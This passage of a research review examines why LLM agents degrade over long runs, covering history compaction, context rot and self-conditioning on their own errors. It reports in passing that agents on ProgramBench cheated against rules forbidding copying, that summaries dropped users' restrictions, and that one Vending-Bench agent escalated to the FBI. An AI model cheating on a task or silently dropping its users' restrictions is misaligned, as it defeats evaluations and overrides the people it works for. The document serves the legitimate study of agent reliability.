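ReSum is such a change. As the history approaches the limit, a second model summarises the evidence so far, what is missing and where to look next. The harness then clears the history and restarts the agent with only the original question and the summary. Without retraining, agents with 3 to 30 billion parameters improved by 4.5% on average over plain ReAct on three sets of questions, with the same limit of 60 tool calls. With a summariser that Wu and colleagues trained for the purpose, the method also consistently beat a harness that kept only the latest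 22,000 tokens. So the window limit was causing some failures, and the choice of what to keep also affected the results.

A gain of 4.5% leaves most failures unexplained. Reinforcement learning under the ReSum procedure added another 8.2%, so some of these failures may occur because agents are not used to working from summaries.

### What summaries get wrong

Chen, Chen and colleagues tested summarisers more directly in *CompAct-Bench* (November 2026). They used tasks that an agent had solved in all three runs: 79 web-search questions, 96 software repairs and 25 office tasks with files and tools. For each task, they stopped one successful run a quarter, half or three quarters of the way through. One of twelve models then compressed the history to about a tenth of its length. The original agent continued from the same point with the task statement, the summary and as many actions as the successful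 run had left.

On average, the agent finished 56.7% of the tasks. It did best with summaries by Claude Opus 5 (68.5%) and worst with those by Doubao Seed 2.1 Pro (46.0%). The agent, the files and the action limit were the same for every summariser, so the 22.5-point gap reflects differences in the summaries.

The fall from 100% is harder to interpret. Even with its full history, the agent might not have finished every task again within a limit set by one successful run. Compression to a tenth is also severe, and many of these runs did not need it, since the software runs averaged only 8,800 tokens. The benchmark therefore measures how much models lose under heavy compression, which may be more than they lose in ordinary use.

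The results also depended on where the agent's progress was stored. Chen and colleagues compared the averages at the three stopping points. For the software tasks, they also ran the agent without any history or summary.

| Stopped after | Search, with summary | Software, with summary | Software, edited files only | Software, original files only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% of the run | 52.9% | 64.0% | 66.7% | 48.5% |
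| 50% | 42.6% | 72.7% | 58.1% | 35.5% |
| 75% | 34.6% | 86.1% | 71.9% | 15.6% |

A search agent's findings exist only in its context, so the later the harness compacts, the more findings it can lose. A software agent has already saved its changes in the files. At the 75% point, it finished 71.9% of the tasks from the edited files alone. Adding the summary raised this by 14 points, presumably because the files do not show which ideas the agent had rejected or what it planned next. At the 25% point, the summary did not help.

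A summary can also misstate the information it keeps. Chen and colleagues compared histories and summaries from failed runs and marked six kinds of error, which could occur together. One is premature commitment, where the summary presents an open question as settled without any new evidence. For example, it might give a promising candidate as the answer before the agent has checked it, so the agent no longer has a reason to check. Premature commitment appeared in 56.7% of the runs that ended early with a wrong result and 46.0% of those that ran out of actions.

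Missing information tended to produce a different failure, in which agents repeated finished work. Among failed runs, this happened 18.2 percentage points more often when the summary had omitted something critical. Because these comparisons cover only failed runs, and summaries that led to success may contain the same errors, they do not show how often each error caused a run to fail.

Such errors have more chances to occur when the context is compacted repeatedly. Salle and colleagues studied this in ProgramBench, where an agent has to rebuild a program from its documentation and a copy that it can run but not read. Three rules are meant to prevent cheating: the agent must not copy the original, must not use the internet, and must write an original implementation. These rules are in the first message, which the harness did not pin. Although the summary prompt explicitly called for constraints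 that should persist, the first summary omitted an average of 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. Later summaries drew on earlier ones, so a lost rule could not be recovered.

The rate of loss slowed after the first summary. The first summaries kept 69% of the rules, and the tenth still contained 36%. If each summary had kept 69% of the remaining rules, only about 3% would have been left after ten. Large differences between the models probably explain part of the slowdown. On average, GPT-5.3-Codex left 2.73 of the three rules out of a summary, GPT-5.4 left out 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6 left out only 0.51.

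Compaction removes the rules, but in these runs agents began cheating before the first compaction, so the missing rules cannot explain how the cheating started. Salle and colleagues suggest that cheating may instead lead agents to leave the rules out, because an agent that is doing something forbidden has little reason to restate the rule against it.

They also examined 44 real coding sessions, in which users had given 269 instructions before a compaction. The next summary kept 81% of them. It lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, but 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. A summariser that mainly keeps what is needed to finish the job would produce this pattern, since the job can be finished without the restrictions.

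### When deletion does little harm

If missing text were the main cause of failure, agents that keep everything should do clearly better than agents that delete earlier steps. Lindenbauer and colleagues tested this on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, with a limit of 250 turns. One agent kept its full history. The second blanked every observation more than ten turns old. The third replaced older turns with summaries, 21 turns at a time, and kept the last ten turns in full.

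| Model | Full history | Old observations blanked | Older turns summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 17.0% | 15.0% | 16.0% |
| Qwen3-32B, with reasoning | 23.0% | 24.6% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3-Coder 480B | 53.4% | 54.8% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 32.8% | 35.6% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 40.4% | 36.4% | 31.4% |

In the first four rows, the differences are within the margin of error. Both shorter versions roughly halved the cost in most cases, and blanking was usually cheaper because it needs no extra model call. Only Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning solved significantly fewer problems after deletion, losing four points with blanking and nine with summaries.

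These models are now old, but the comparison helps show which information matters. Blanking old tool output leaves every thought and action in place, so the agent keeps its own conclusions and a record of which files it has read. It can reopen a file if it needs the contents. The experiment shows that a software agent can do without most of its old tool output, but not that it can do without its earlier thoughts and actions, or that a search agent can safely lose a web page it may never find again.

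Salle and colleagues found similar resilience in newer models and much longer runs. They forced compaction at thresholds between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. At the lowest threshold, the GPT models compacted 15 to 28 times per run. At the highest, Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.3-Codex compacted at most twice on average. The scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 hardly changed on PaperBench or ProgramBench. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model, scored about 0.60 on PaperBench when it compacted late and 0.38 when it compacted early, but its ProgramBench score hardly changed. The tests covered only three papers and two programs.

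In another version, the harness saved the complete history to a file before each compaction and put the file's location in the summary. If the agents were failing because they lacked the deleted text, this should have helped. It made no clear difference to the two newer models on PaperBench, and GPT-5.3-Codex did worse, at about 0.24. A saved history only helps if the agent detects that something is missing and looks it up.

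Salle and colleagues state their explanation in their title. In these benchmarks the goal never changes and the work accumulates on disk, so an agent can recover most of what compaction removes. On this reading, their results are consistent with those of CompAct-Bench, because deletion does much harm only when the context is the sole record of the agent's progress.

### Vending-Bench and the timing of breakdowns

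The best-known evidence against the deletion account comes from *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine. The agent starts with $500, pays $2 a day, and has to find suppliers, order goods, stock the machine and set prices. Each job is simple, but a run lasts up to 2,000 messages. The harness gives the model the latest 30,000 tokens of history and drops the rest. For anything older, the agent has a scratchpad and two searchable stores with no size limit.

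Every model had runs that collapsed. In the shortest run of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best model overall, the agent wrongly believed that an order had arrived and could not stock the machine. It declared the business closed, discovered that the daily fee was still being charged, and reported this to the FBI as a financial crime. Backlund and Petersson compared the day each model's context window filled with the day it stopped selling, averaged over five runs.

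| Model | Window full | Sales stop | Difference in days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | day 51 | day 102 | +51 |
| o3-mini | 52 | 86 | +34 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 65 | +15 |
| GPT-4o mini | 57 | 71 | +14 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 9 | 15 | +6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 47 | 50 | +3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33 | 35 | +2 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 32 | 8 | −24 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 111 | 25 | −86 |

The correlation between the two days is only 0.167. They concluded that the breakdowns did not seem to "stem from memory limits".

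The table does not support such a broad conclusion. Backlund and Petersson were mainly testing whether a growing input causes the decline, and for that question it matters that Sonnet carried on for 51 days after its input had stopped growing. But a rolling window removes nothing until it is full and then removes something at every step. If deletion is the cause, the harm should therefore come after the window fills, whenever the harness drops a fact that the agent still needs. This fits seven of the nine models, which stopped selling after their windows had filled.

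The correlation is also fragile, because it rests on nine averages and rises from 0.17 to 0.81 without Gemini 2.0 Pro. The higher figure does not prove that deletion caused the breakdowns, since a model that lets more days pass per message will reach both events on a later day. Finding the cause would require running the same agent with and without the deleted text, as ReSum and CompAct-Bench come close to doing.

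The transcripts support the objection more strongly than the correlation does. According to Backlund and Petersson, most collapses began when the agent tried to restock on the morning of the expected delivery date given in an e-mail, but the goods arrived later that day. The agent had misread its situation, which could happen without any earlier message being deleted. Two of the models also stopped selling, on average, well before their context windows were full, and deletion cannot have caused failures that happened before it began.

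Storage outside the window did not prevent the collapses either. Sonnet wrote a long summary of each day on its scratchpad but never read one back, and no part of the loop returned the summaries to the context. This is a fault in how the agent maintains its state more than a shortage of memory.

Newer editions of the test haven't settled this point. Andon Labs, the company behind the simulation, has replaced the original with *Vending-Bench 2*, which runs for a simulated year. According to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, this edition adds dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and refund demands, and scores a model on its final bank balance. In *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), Andon Labs reported average balances of $15,515 for GPT-6 Astra, $14,428 for GPT-6 Sol and $9,235 for Claude Opus 5.5, from the same $500 start. It estimates that a strong human strategy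 could make about $63,000.

*AutoVend* (2026) points out that it is hard to tell from final outcomes why an agent succeeded or failed. An agent's balance depends on its bargaining and pricing as well as its memory. Petersson (2026), in a talk also called *Vending-Bench*, reported that Claude Opus 4.8 had earned less than its predecessor, and linked this to Anthropic's account of having removed some business training. If that explanation is right, the drop had nothing to do with what the harness deletes.

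In another experiment from the original paper, Backlund and Petersson ran GPT-4o mini with context windows of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, and the agents with larger windows did worse. This is hard to explain by deletion. If lost text were the only problem, a larger window should have helped or at worst made no difference. The experiment used only one small model, with five runs per setting, but it suggests that text kept in the context can also harm performance.

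## Second explanation: the model fails to use what it still sees

According to the second explanation, an agent's state degrades even if the harness deletes nothing, because the model becomes worse at finding and combining information as the surrounding text grows. Researchers call this context rot. It would explain why GPT-4o mini managed its vending machine worse when its context held more of its history.

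*Context Rot* (2025), a report from the AI retrieval company Chroma, grew out of work with coding agents. In a separate account with the same title, one of the researchers describes reading records of agents working on software problems. Late in a run, the agents made senseless choices, such as repeating a mistake or ignoring something important they had already found.

If deletion causes such behaviour, restoring the lost text should help, whereas context rot predicts that the same information will be more useful in a shorter context. The proposed mechanisms for context rot concern where information appears in the text, how much other text competes with it, and how much the model can compute before it writes something down.

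### Position in the text

*Lost in the Middle* (2023) is the classic study of how the position of information in the context affects a model's use of it. The study gave models a question and a set of documents, one of which contained the answer, and varied that document's position. It also asked models to look up entries in a long list of keys and values. Accuracy was highest when the relevant text was near the beginning or end, and lowest when it was in the middle. *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between* (2024) summarises the results and notes that no model did equally well at every position.

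In a ReAct context, the task comes first and the latest observation comes last, so most of what the agent has learned lies in the middle. A finding is at the end when it arrives, and each later step moves it further from the end.

Later tests found less consistent effects of position. *HELMET* (2024) placed facts at six depths in contexts of up to 128,000 tokens. Models generally did best with the most recent text, and in long inputs they often did better with the middle than with the beginning. That pattern would make an agent's original task harder to use, whereas the 2023 pattern would make it easier. Chroma tried 11 positions in a simple retrieval test and found no notable differences.

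The failure to find facts in the middle of long contexts has since largely disappeared. *The shelf life of LLM findings* (Queen and Zou, 2026) retested 50 published findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. It classes this one as expired, meaning that at most a fifth of the original effect remains. Some models may still show it, but a fact's position in the context is now a poor general explanation for why agents lose track.

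### Competition for attention

Attention weights sum to one, so every token that receives some weight leaves less for the others. Consider an idealised attention head, a single one of the many attention operations in a model. One relevant token has a score of 8, and n other tokens each have a score of 0. The weight of each token is proportional to the exponential of its score, and e^0 = 1, so the relevant token's weight is

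w = e^8 / (e^8 + n)

If the relevant token's attention score is 8 higher than every other token's, softmax gives it e^8, or about 2,981, times the weight of each. It then gets about three quarters of the total weight among 1,000 other tokens, but only about 3% among 100,000, even though its score has not changed.

| Other tokens | Weight of the relevant token | Score it would need for 75% |
|---|---|---|
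| 1,000 | 75% | 8.0 |
| 10,000 | 23% | 10.3 |
| 100,000 | 3% | 12.6 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.3% | 14.9 |

The last column rises by 2.3 each time the context becomes ten times longer. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) derives the general rule that the gap in scores must grow with the logarithm of the length. A model could learn to produce larger gaps, but *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (2024) proves that the scores in a standard transformer have an upper bound, so its attention must eventually spread out as the context grows. The proof does not show that this happens at lengths that matter in practice.

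The example leaves out several things. Irrelevant tokens in a real model do not all score 0, and one distractor that also scored 8 would take as much weight as 2,981 ordinary tokens, cutting the relevant token's share among 1,000 others from 75% to 43%. An agent's history is full of potential distractors, such as old versions of a file or results from similar searches. Models also learn to put much of their attention on the first few tokens regardless of their meaning, which *FocuSFT* (2026) describes as further reducing the weight available for content. However, some newer designs attend only to the k highest-scoring items, which limits how far attention can spread, as *DashAttention* (2026) explains. A real model also has many heads in many layers, and one head may find what another misses.

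A small weight also doesn't necessarily mean the information is lost. If the values of the other 100,000 tokens pointed in random directions, they would mostly cancel out, and a 3% contribution would still stand out clearly. Whether they cancel has to be measured.

Gollapudi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) made that measurement in *Can Language Models Actually Retrieve In-Context?*, using a small model with 0.6 billion parameters. They trained it to read a collection of documents and name the one that answered a query, then enlarged the collection from 500 documents to 10,000, or about a million tokens. They calculated how much of the attention output in one layer came from the correct document. They also compared the model with a conventional search index built on the same base model. The index encodes each document separately, so documents do not compete for attention.

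| Documents | Correct document's share of the output | Model finds it | Search index finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.91 | 95.8% | 95.5% |
| 1,000 | 0.74 | 75.2% | 75.2% |
| 2,500 | 0.19 | 43.8% | 52.8% |
| 5,000 | 0.06 | 18.8% | 38.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.2% | 20.2% |

The irrelevant values did not cancel out: the layer's total output shrank by only about a third, and nearly all of it now came from the wrong documents. When Gollapudi and colleagues restricted the later layers' attention to the 256 best-scoring documents, accuracy with 10,000 documents rose from 0.2% to 18.8%. This is good evidence that competition for attention caused the collapse in this model, which was trained on collections of only 256 documents.

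The search index also became much less accurate, because the larger collections contained many more documents that closely resembled the right one. Gemini 3 Flash, a much larger commercial model, fell from 95.0% to 16.2% on the same test. Its decline is close to that of the index, so most of it may be due to the harder search rather than diluted attention.

### What one pass can compute

Looking up a fact is different from working out the current state. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal are in rooms 1, 2 and 3. Ann and Ben swap rooms, then Ben and Cal swap, then Ann and Cal. Ann is now back in room 1, but this isn't written anywhere in the text. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) defines state tracking as computing the new state of the world from an initial state and a sequence of actions. A coding agent has to track state to work out what a file contains after a series of edits.

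A transformer passes each token through a fixed number of layers. Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026), in *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, write a state update as

s_t = f(s_{t−1}, x_t)

where s_t is the new state, s_{t−1} the old one and x_t the latest input. Within one pass, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. The new state depends on the old state, so the model has to compute it in a higher layer. If each update takes one layer, a model with 60 layers can make 60 updates before it runs out.

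Some problems allow a shortcut. A transformer can merge two swaps into one rearrangement before working out who is in which room. One layer can merge swaps 1 and 2, swaps 3 and 4, and so on, and the next layer can merge the results, so a thousand swaps take ten rounds of merging. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) found that transformers trained on sequences of swaps learned a method much like this. Some first used a simpler calculation to rule out some possible answers.

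The shortcut raises the limit but doesn't remove it. According to *Olmo Hybrid*, if a standard conjecture in complexity theory is true, no transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve the hard cases of state tracking at every length. Training may also fail to find a method that exists. In *Learning State-Tracking from Code Using Linear RNNs*, Siems, Grazzi and colleagues (2026) turned state-tracking problems into records of running code. Transformers failed to learn them, but certain recurrent networks, which carry a state from one token to the next, succeeded.

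Models can fail well below any theoretical limit. *Learning to Read Events for Exact State Tracking with Frozen Language Models* (Lee, 2026) gave a 27-billion-parameter model sequences of rearrangements of five items and asked for the final order. When the model had to answer without written reasoning, it got only 3 of 100 two-event sequences right, typically because it repeated the latest event as if that were the new state. When it wrote out intermediate steps, it got 96 of 100 right. A large model has enough layers for two updates, so the depth limit does not explain this failure. The model had apparently not learned to combine the updates without writing out the steps.

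Writing the state down helps because the model reads its own output. A state computed in a high layer becomes text, which enters the next pass at the bottom, with every layer available again. ReAct's thoughts can provide this text when they describe the current situation. The model then only has to work through what has happened since the last such description, which may be a single new observation or thirty steps.

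A model can fail to use state that is written in its context. Mozer and colleagues report a guessing game in which a Gemini 3 model chose the number 42 in its reasoning. When the user guessed 42, the model answered "lower", even though its choice was in its input.

### How much information can reach the end of the text

The number of layers is one constraint on a single pass. *Lost in Transmission* (Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2025) proposes another, which is that models can carry only a small amount of information accurately from earlier tokens to later ones. Its mathematical model splits the input at any point into an earlier and a later part. The earlier part can pass on a summary of *a* bits, which can't depend on what follows because attention runs only backwards. The later part can also look up *b* individual tokens from the earlier part.

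A problem is easy in this model if fixed values of a and b are enough for inputs of any length, and hard if they have to grow with the input. Reading the item at a given position is easy because it takes one lookup. Deciding whether a list contains more ones than zeros is hard because the summary has to keep a running count. Tracing a value through a chain of variable assignments is also hard.

Another hard problem is to name something that appears in one list but not in a second, such as a requirement that the agent has not yet met. Schnabel and colleagues prove that the information needed grows with the number of possible items. One bit per item is enough, but a few lookups are not. This suggests that an agent can be good at answering "what did that file contain?" and bad at answering "what have I not done yet?" from the same history.

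Experiments with GPT, Claude and Gemini models fitted the theory well. Without written reasoning, most models handled the easy problems at all lengths, but no model did better than guessing on the hard ones once the input parameter n reached 200 (a list of 200 digits in the majority problem). More realistic tasks showed the same split. Models were much more reliable at finding one negative hotel review among positive ones than at judging whether most of the reviews were positive.

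Schnabel and colleagues also prove that writing out steps can break any solvable problem into pieces that each need only two bits and three lookups, although the number of steps may be impractically large. Two reasoning models, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, did very well on the hard problems, sometimes writing more than 10,000 tokens to solve them. The theory does not explain why the capacity is so small.

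### The same question in a longer input

If these mechanisms are at work, a model should answer a question less well when its input includes irrelevant text. Chroma tested this with 18 models. In one experiment, the models answered 306 questions about a user's past conversations, once with the full history (about 113,000 tokens) and once with only the relevant parts (about 300 tokens). Every model did significantly better with the short version. Reasoning before answering raised scores on both versions but did not close the gap.

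Some of the errors look like forgetting. Asked how many days had passed between two events, Claude Sonnet 4 replied that the chat history did not give the dates, although it did. In another experiment, Chroma added sentences that resembled the right answer, such as a writing tip from a professor when the question asked for one from a classmate. One such distractor lowered accuracy and four lowered it further, as competition for attention would predict. More surprisingly, all 18 models found a fact more easily among shuffled sentences than in coherent essays. Chroma does not explain the mechanism.

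In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested whether longer inputs make models answer worse even when they can still find the relevant information. They put up to 30,000 tokens of filler between the information and the question in short arithmetic, general-knowledge and programming problems. In a separate request, they asked the model to recite the problem word for word. With the longest filler, the small open model Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge problems perfectly, but its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2%.

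Du and colleagues ran two variations that help to separate the mechanisms. In the first, they masked the filler so that the model could not attend to it, which rules out competition for attention. Llama's accuracy at adding three numbers from a list of fifty still fell from 97% to 47%, although only the distance between the numbers and the question had changed. In the second, they put blank spaces at the start of the input and the information directly before the question. This kept the distance the same as in the short version, but accuracy still fell by up to 20%. Distance and the amount of text can therefore each reduce accuracy independently.

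The larger commercial models of the time were more robust. With blank spaces as filler, GPT-4o lost at most 8.5 points on any task, and Gemini 2.0 improved on arithmetic problems. The main exception was a Claude model, which lost up to 68 points on general knowledge.

Du and colleagues also tried having the model first copy out the relevant information and then solve the problem in a new request that contained only this copy. With about 26,000 tokens of filler, this raised the accuracy of Mistral-7B, another small open model, from 35.5% to 66.7% on arithmetic problems. GPT-4o gained at most four points on a different test. The method works only if the model can tell which information is relevant, and an agent often cannot know this until later.

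### Agents in larger environments

*LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) tested agents directly in a ReAct harness on 15 office and data tasks, such as collecting exam dates from a course website and e-mails. The instructions stayed the same while the material an agent had to read grew from 8,000 to 256,000 tokens. Each model did 75 runs at each size.

| Model | Context window | 8K | 32K | 128K | 256K |
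|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 200K | 96.0% | 84.0% | 34.0% | 14.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 400K | 72.0% | 60.0% | 38.7% | 21.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1,050K | 64.0% | 40.0% | 21.3% | 17.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 130K | 78.7% | 61.3% | 10.7% | 6.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 260K | 74.7% | 38.7% | 8.0% | 2.7% |

Some of this decline occurred because the harness deleted the oldest text when a context overflowed. But deletion cannot explain Gemini 3 Flash's decline at 128K, because its average run was about 101,000 tokens and its context window holds more than a million.

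More material also gives an agent more chances to make a mistake, even if the instructions do not change, because it has more courses to check. If each 8,000 tokens carried the same independent risk of failure, a model that scored 96% at 8K would score 0.96^32, or 27%, at 256K. Claude Opus 4.5 did worse than that, but it also lost text to truncation. For GPT-5.2, the same calculation gives a score close to zero, but the model scored 21.3%. The falling scores alone therefore do not show that accuracy per step declined.

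Records of one run show that an agent correctly read a machine's vibration level as 1.61 and later wrote it down as 2.46. This is context rot in the strict sense, since the correct figure was still available. In another run, an agent had to find every product in a shop that met certain criteria. It fetched the first 100, found no matches and stopped, although the shop had more than 200. The remaining products never entered the context. Zeng and colleagues found that the number of tool calls agents made stopped rising once the material reached about 96,000 tokens. A long context may have made the agents less thorough, but part of the decline comes from information they never collected.

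### Search agents that give up

In *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how lengthy searches end. They ran four large open models on three sets of difficult research questions, with a limit of 100 turns, and repeated every experiment five times. Another model sorted the outcomes into categories, and its labels matched those of human experts in 98.7% of 300 cases.

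On two of the three question sets, no run reached the turn limit or filled the context window, so the failures there had other causes. On BrowseComp, GLM-4.7 gave up in 38.6% of runs, gave a wrong answer while admitting doubt in 19.6%, and gave a confident wrong answer in 8.0%. MiniMax-M2.5 rarely gave up, but it gave a wrong answer while admitting doubt in 48.2% of runs. Giving up and admitting doubt about a wrong answer both became more common as the context grew.

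Harder questions also take longer, so this pattern could arise without any context rot. To test whether the accumulated text was responsible, Xia and colleagues deleted parts of it. The harness kept the latest three turns in full and removed the older tool results, the older reasoning, or both. Without the older tool results, Qwen3.5-397B's average context on BrowseComp shrank from 57,800 to 20,700 tokens, and its runs grew from 22 turns to 41. Removing either kind of text reduced the overall rate of giving up and doubtful wrong answers. Removing both nearly eliminated these outcomes, but many more runs ended without an answer.

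The experiment shows that old text caused agents to stop, but not that they were using the text badly. An ideal agent would also lower its estimate of success after dozens of fruitless searches, and an agent that cannot see its failures has no reason to stop. The content of the history may matter as well as its length, because runs in which the agent gave up or made a doubtful guess contained more steps without progress. Still, Qwen3.5-397B and GLM-4.7 used on average less than a third of their 100 turns on BrowseComp, so many of their runs stopped with plenty of turns left.

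### How much do retrieval tests reveal about agents?

Most of the controlled evidence comes from tests of whether a model can find a planted fact, and critics can reasonably doubt that the results apply well to agents. An agent chooses what to read, can reopen a file, and can write down its conclusions. Its history is mostly material about its own task rather than blank spaces or unrelated essays.

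Artificial tests can also make models look better than they are. Gollapudi and colleagues examined a model built for very long inputs, which had earlier scored nearly perfectly on planted facts. On real search queries, its accuracy fell from 93.8% with 500 documents to 16.0% with 10,000. The documents in a real search resemble each other, so the right one is harder to recognise than a planted fact usually is.

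The most relevant experiments vary how much history an agent carries while keeping its task the same. In tests by Lindenbauer and colleagues and by Salle and colleagues, blanking old tool results or compacting the context sooner mostly made little difference, though removing old text should have helped if that text did serious harm. The benefit of a shorter context may have offset the loss of information, but either effect could have been large only if the other was too.

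LOCA-bench includes a similar comparison at 128K. Clearing old tool results raised the scores of Gemini 3 Flash, GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V3.2 by 1.3 to 2.7 points, which is one or two runs out of 75. Letting the model write programs that processed tool results outside the context helped more, raising GPT-5.2 from 38.7% to 49.3% and DeepSeek-V3.2 from 10.7% to 24.0%. But a program also goes through every page of results without stopping early, so the shorter context may not explain the whole gain.

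Context rot is therefore well established in controlled tests, but how many of agents' failures it causes is uncertain. It probably matters more for an agent that must combine observations from its whole history, such as one compiling exam dates from dozens of messages, than for a coding agent, which saves its progress in files.

### Where current models stand

Recent models handle long inputs much better, though unevenly. In MRCR, a demanding test, the model must reproduce the reply to one of several similar requests hidden in a long conversation. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) lists scores from March for the version with eight requests. At about a million tokens, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 76%, GPT-5.4 scored 36.6% and Gemini 3 Pro scored 24.5%. The software company CodingFleet later listed 74.0% for GPT-5.5 but only 32.2% for Claude Opus 4.7, so a newer model is not always better at this.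 All of these models have successors.

Queen and Zou found that models still have trouble with instructions spread over several turns, though less than before. Following such instructions is closer to an agent's situation than finding one fact in a document.

Lee tested state tracking on newer models in November 2026. Each document described five people in five rooms and then listed up to 1,000 swaps, and the model had to give everyone's final room. The models could reason in writing but not run code. With 1,000 swaps, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol solved all five documents. GPT-6.2 Sol and Gemini 4 solved four, and Grok 4.7 solved one. Four others, including the smaller GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna, solved none.

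Claude Sonnet 5.5 had to reason at length to succeed, typically using about 3,100 tokens for 100 swaps and 27,700 for 1,000. An agent that reconstructed its state from the full history at every step would have to do a similar amount of reasoning each time.

Lee also tested reading separately from calculation. In a second version of the test, the model only listed who had swapped with whom, and an ordinary program applied the swaps in order. Lee ran seven models on both versions at 1,000 swaps. With the program, all seven solved every document, including four models that had solved none without it. Those four could read each event correctly but could not keep track of the running result. Two much smaller models, with 4 billion parameters each, solved three of the five documents. But each request in this version covered only 50 lines, so the shorter context may also have helped.

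## Third explanation: the agent repeats its own errors

Agents get stuck even when their histories are short. Yao and colleagues read 50 of ReAct's failed runs on HotpotQA, where the limit was seven steps. They attributed 23% of the failures to searches that returned nothing useful, 29% to correct answers whose wording did not match the answer key, and 47% to wrong reasoning, which included runs where the model kept repeating the same thoughts and actions. They call this repetition frequent and specific to ReAct, though they did not count it separately. Deleted text and long contexts are unlikely causes in runs this short.

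According to the third explanation, both the length of the history and its content degrade the agent's performance. A language model learns to continue text, and a likely continuation of text full of mistakes is another mistake. In an agent loop, the model's own errors become part of the text it continues.

An agent may repeat an action even though its history shows that the action failed. It may also keep citing a false statement it wrote earlier, or trust an observation that was true when it arrived but no longer is.

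### Planting errors in the history

Sinha and colleagues call the general effect self-conditioning. They tested it with their running-total task, where each turn adds one word's number to the total. They replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, set the share that were wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Every version had the same number of turns, so length could not explain a difference between them. The version with no wrong answers showed the effect of length alone.

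Even with an error-free history, accuracy at turn 100 was lower than at the start, and it fell further as the share of wrong answers in the history rose. Length affected larger models much less. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was error-free, but planted errors still made them less accurate.

The damage depends on how strongly past errors raise the chance of new ones. Suppose a model makes errors on 1% of turns when its history is clean, and each percentage point of errors in the history adds half a point to that rate. In the long run the error rate e settles where

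e = 1% + 0.5e

which gives 2%. If each point adds 0.9 points instead, the rate settles at 10%. Weak self-conditioning therefore raises the error rate modestly, and only strong self-conditioning comes close to a collapse.

Reasoning before each answer removed the effect in Qwen3 models in thinking mode, which were trained with reinforcement learning to reason first. At turn 100, they were as accurate when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. Sinha and colleagues suggest two reasons. The training may have made the models favor completing the task over producing likely text. The harness also removed the reasoning from earlier turns, and the new reasoning did not refer back to earlier answers. The words from every turn were still in the context, so a model could in principle work out the total without relying on any previous answer. An agent that has spent 100 steps searching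 or editing files usually cannot start over so easily.

Prompting Gemma 3 models to reason step by step did not stop their accuracy from falling. The models stopped reasoning unless their earlier reasoning stayed in the history, so Sinha and colleagues generated reasoning with errors in it and added it to the history. A ReAct history resembles this setting more than the successful one, because it keeps every thought. Codex also keeps its earlier reasoning, but it runs on models trained to reason, and Sinha and colleagues did not test that combination.

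Sinha and colleagues tried two other remedies. When they told models to recheck the previous total at each turn, Gemma 3 did better at first but filled its context sooner, and the Qwen3 thinking models sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking. Keeping only the most recent turns worked better, and the fewer turns the harness kept, the longer the model lasted. In this task the model needs only the latest total and the new word, but an agent searching fifteen drawers would need to remember which ones it had already checked. Dropping old turns also both removes errors and shortens the context, so the improvement does not show which of the two mattered.

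### Repeated actions

A failed action is normally followed by an error message, which ought to make the model less likely to try it again. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured whether it does. For a failed action a, an error message o and the context C before the attempt, the corrective gain is

G = log π(a | C) − log π(a | C, a, o)

where π is the probability that the model writes the action. G is positive if recording the failure makes a repeat less likely. Gumaan tested six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, on simulated tool calls and on program repair. G was negative for all of them. Given four candidate actions, the probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it.

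To find out why, Gumaan replaced the error message with an acknowledgement that did not indicate whether the call had worked. The text of the call alone accounted for 83% of the effect, so the models were mainly copying a string already in their context. An instruction not to repeat the call made no real difference. Replacing the call with a short description of what had gone wrong removed 76% of the effect.

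Deleting the failed attempt and trying again was the worst option, with 2.6 times as many exact repeats. The deletion restored the context that had produced the failure, and a model using greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, will then produce the same call. Yao and colleagues suspected that greedy decoding caused ReAct's loops. It cannot be the whole cause, because ReAct's context changes after every step. For a loop to occur, the new context must also make the model likely to repeat the old action, and Gumaan's results show how that can happen.

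It is uncertain how far this applies to current agents, because the models were very small and the copying effect was weaker in the larger ones. Gumaan also created the failing calls by altering correct ones, so that every model faced the same mistakes rather than its own.

Larger search agents rarely repeat themselves word for word. Liu and Zhu tested six agents and counted a query as a repeat if its wording overlapped with the previous one by at least 85%. The repeat rate was 5.0% for gpt-oss-120b, the least accurate agent, and at most 1.5% for the others, once they had excluded malformed calls. GLM 5.1, the most accurate, had a rate of 0.0%.

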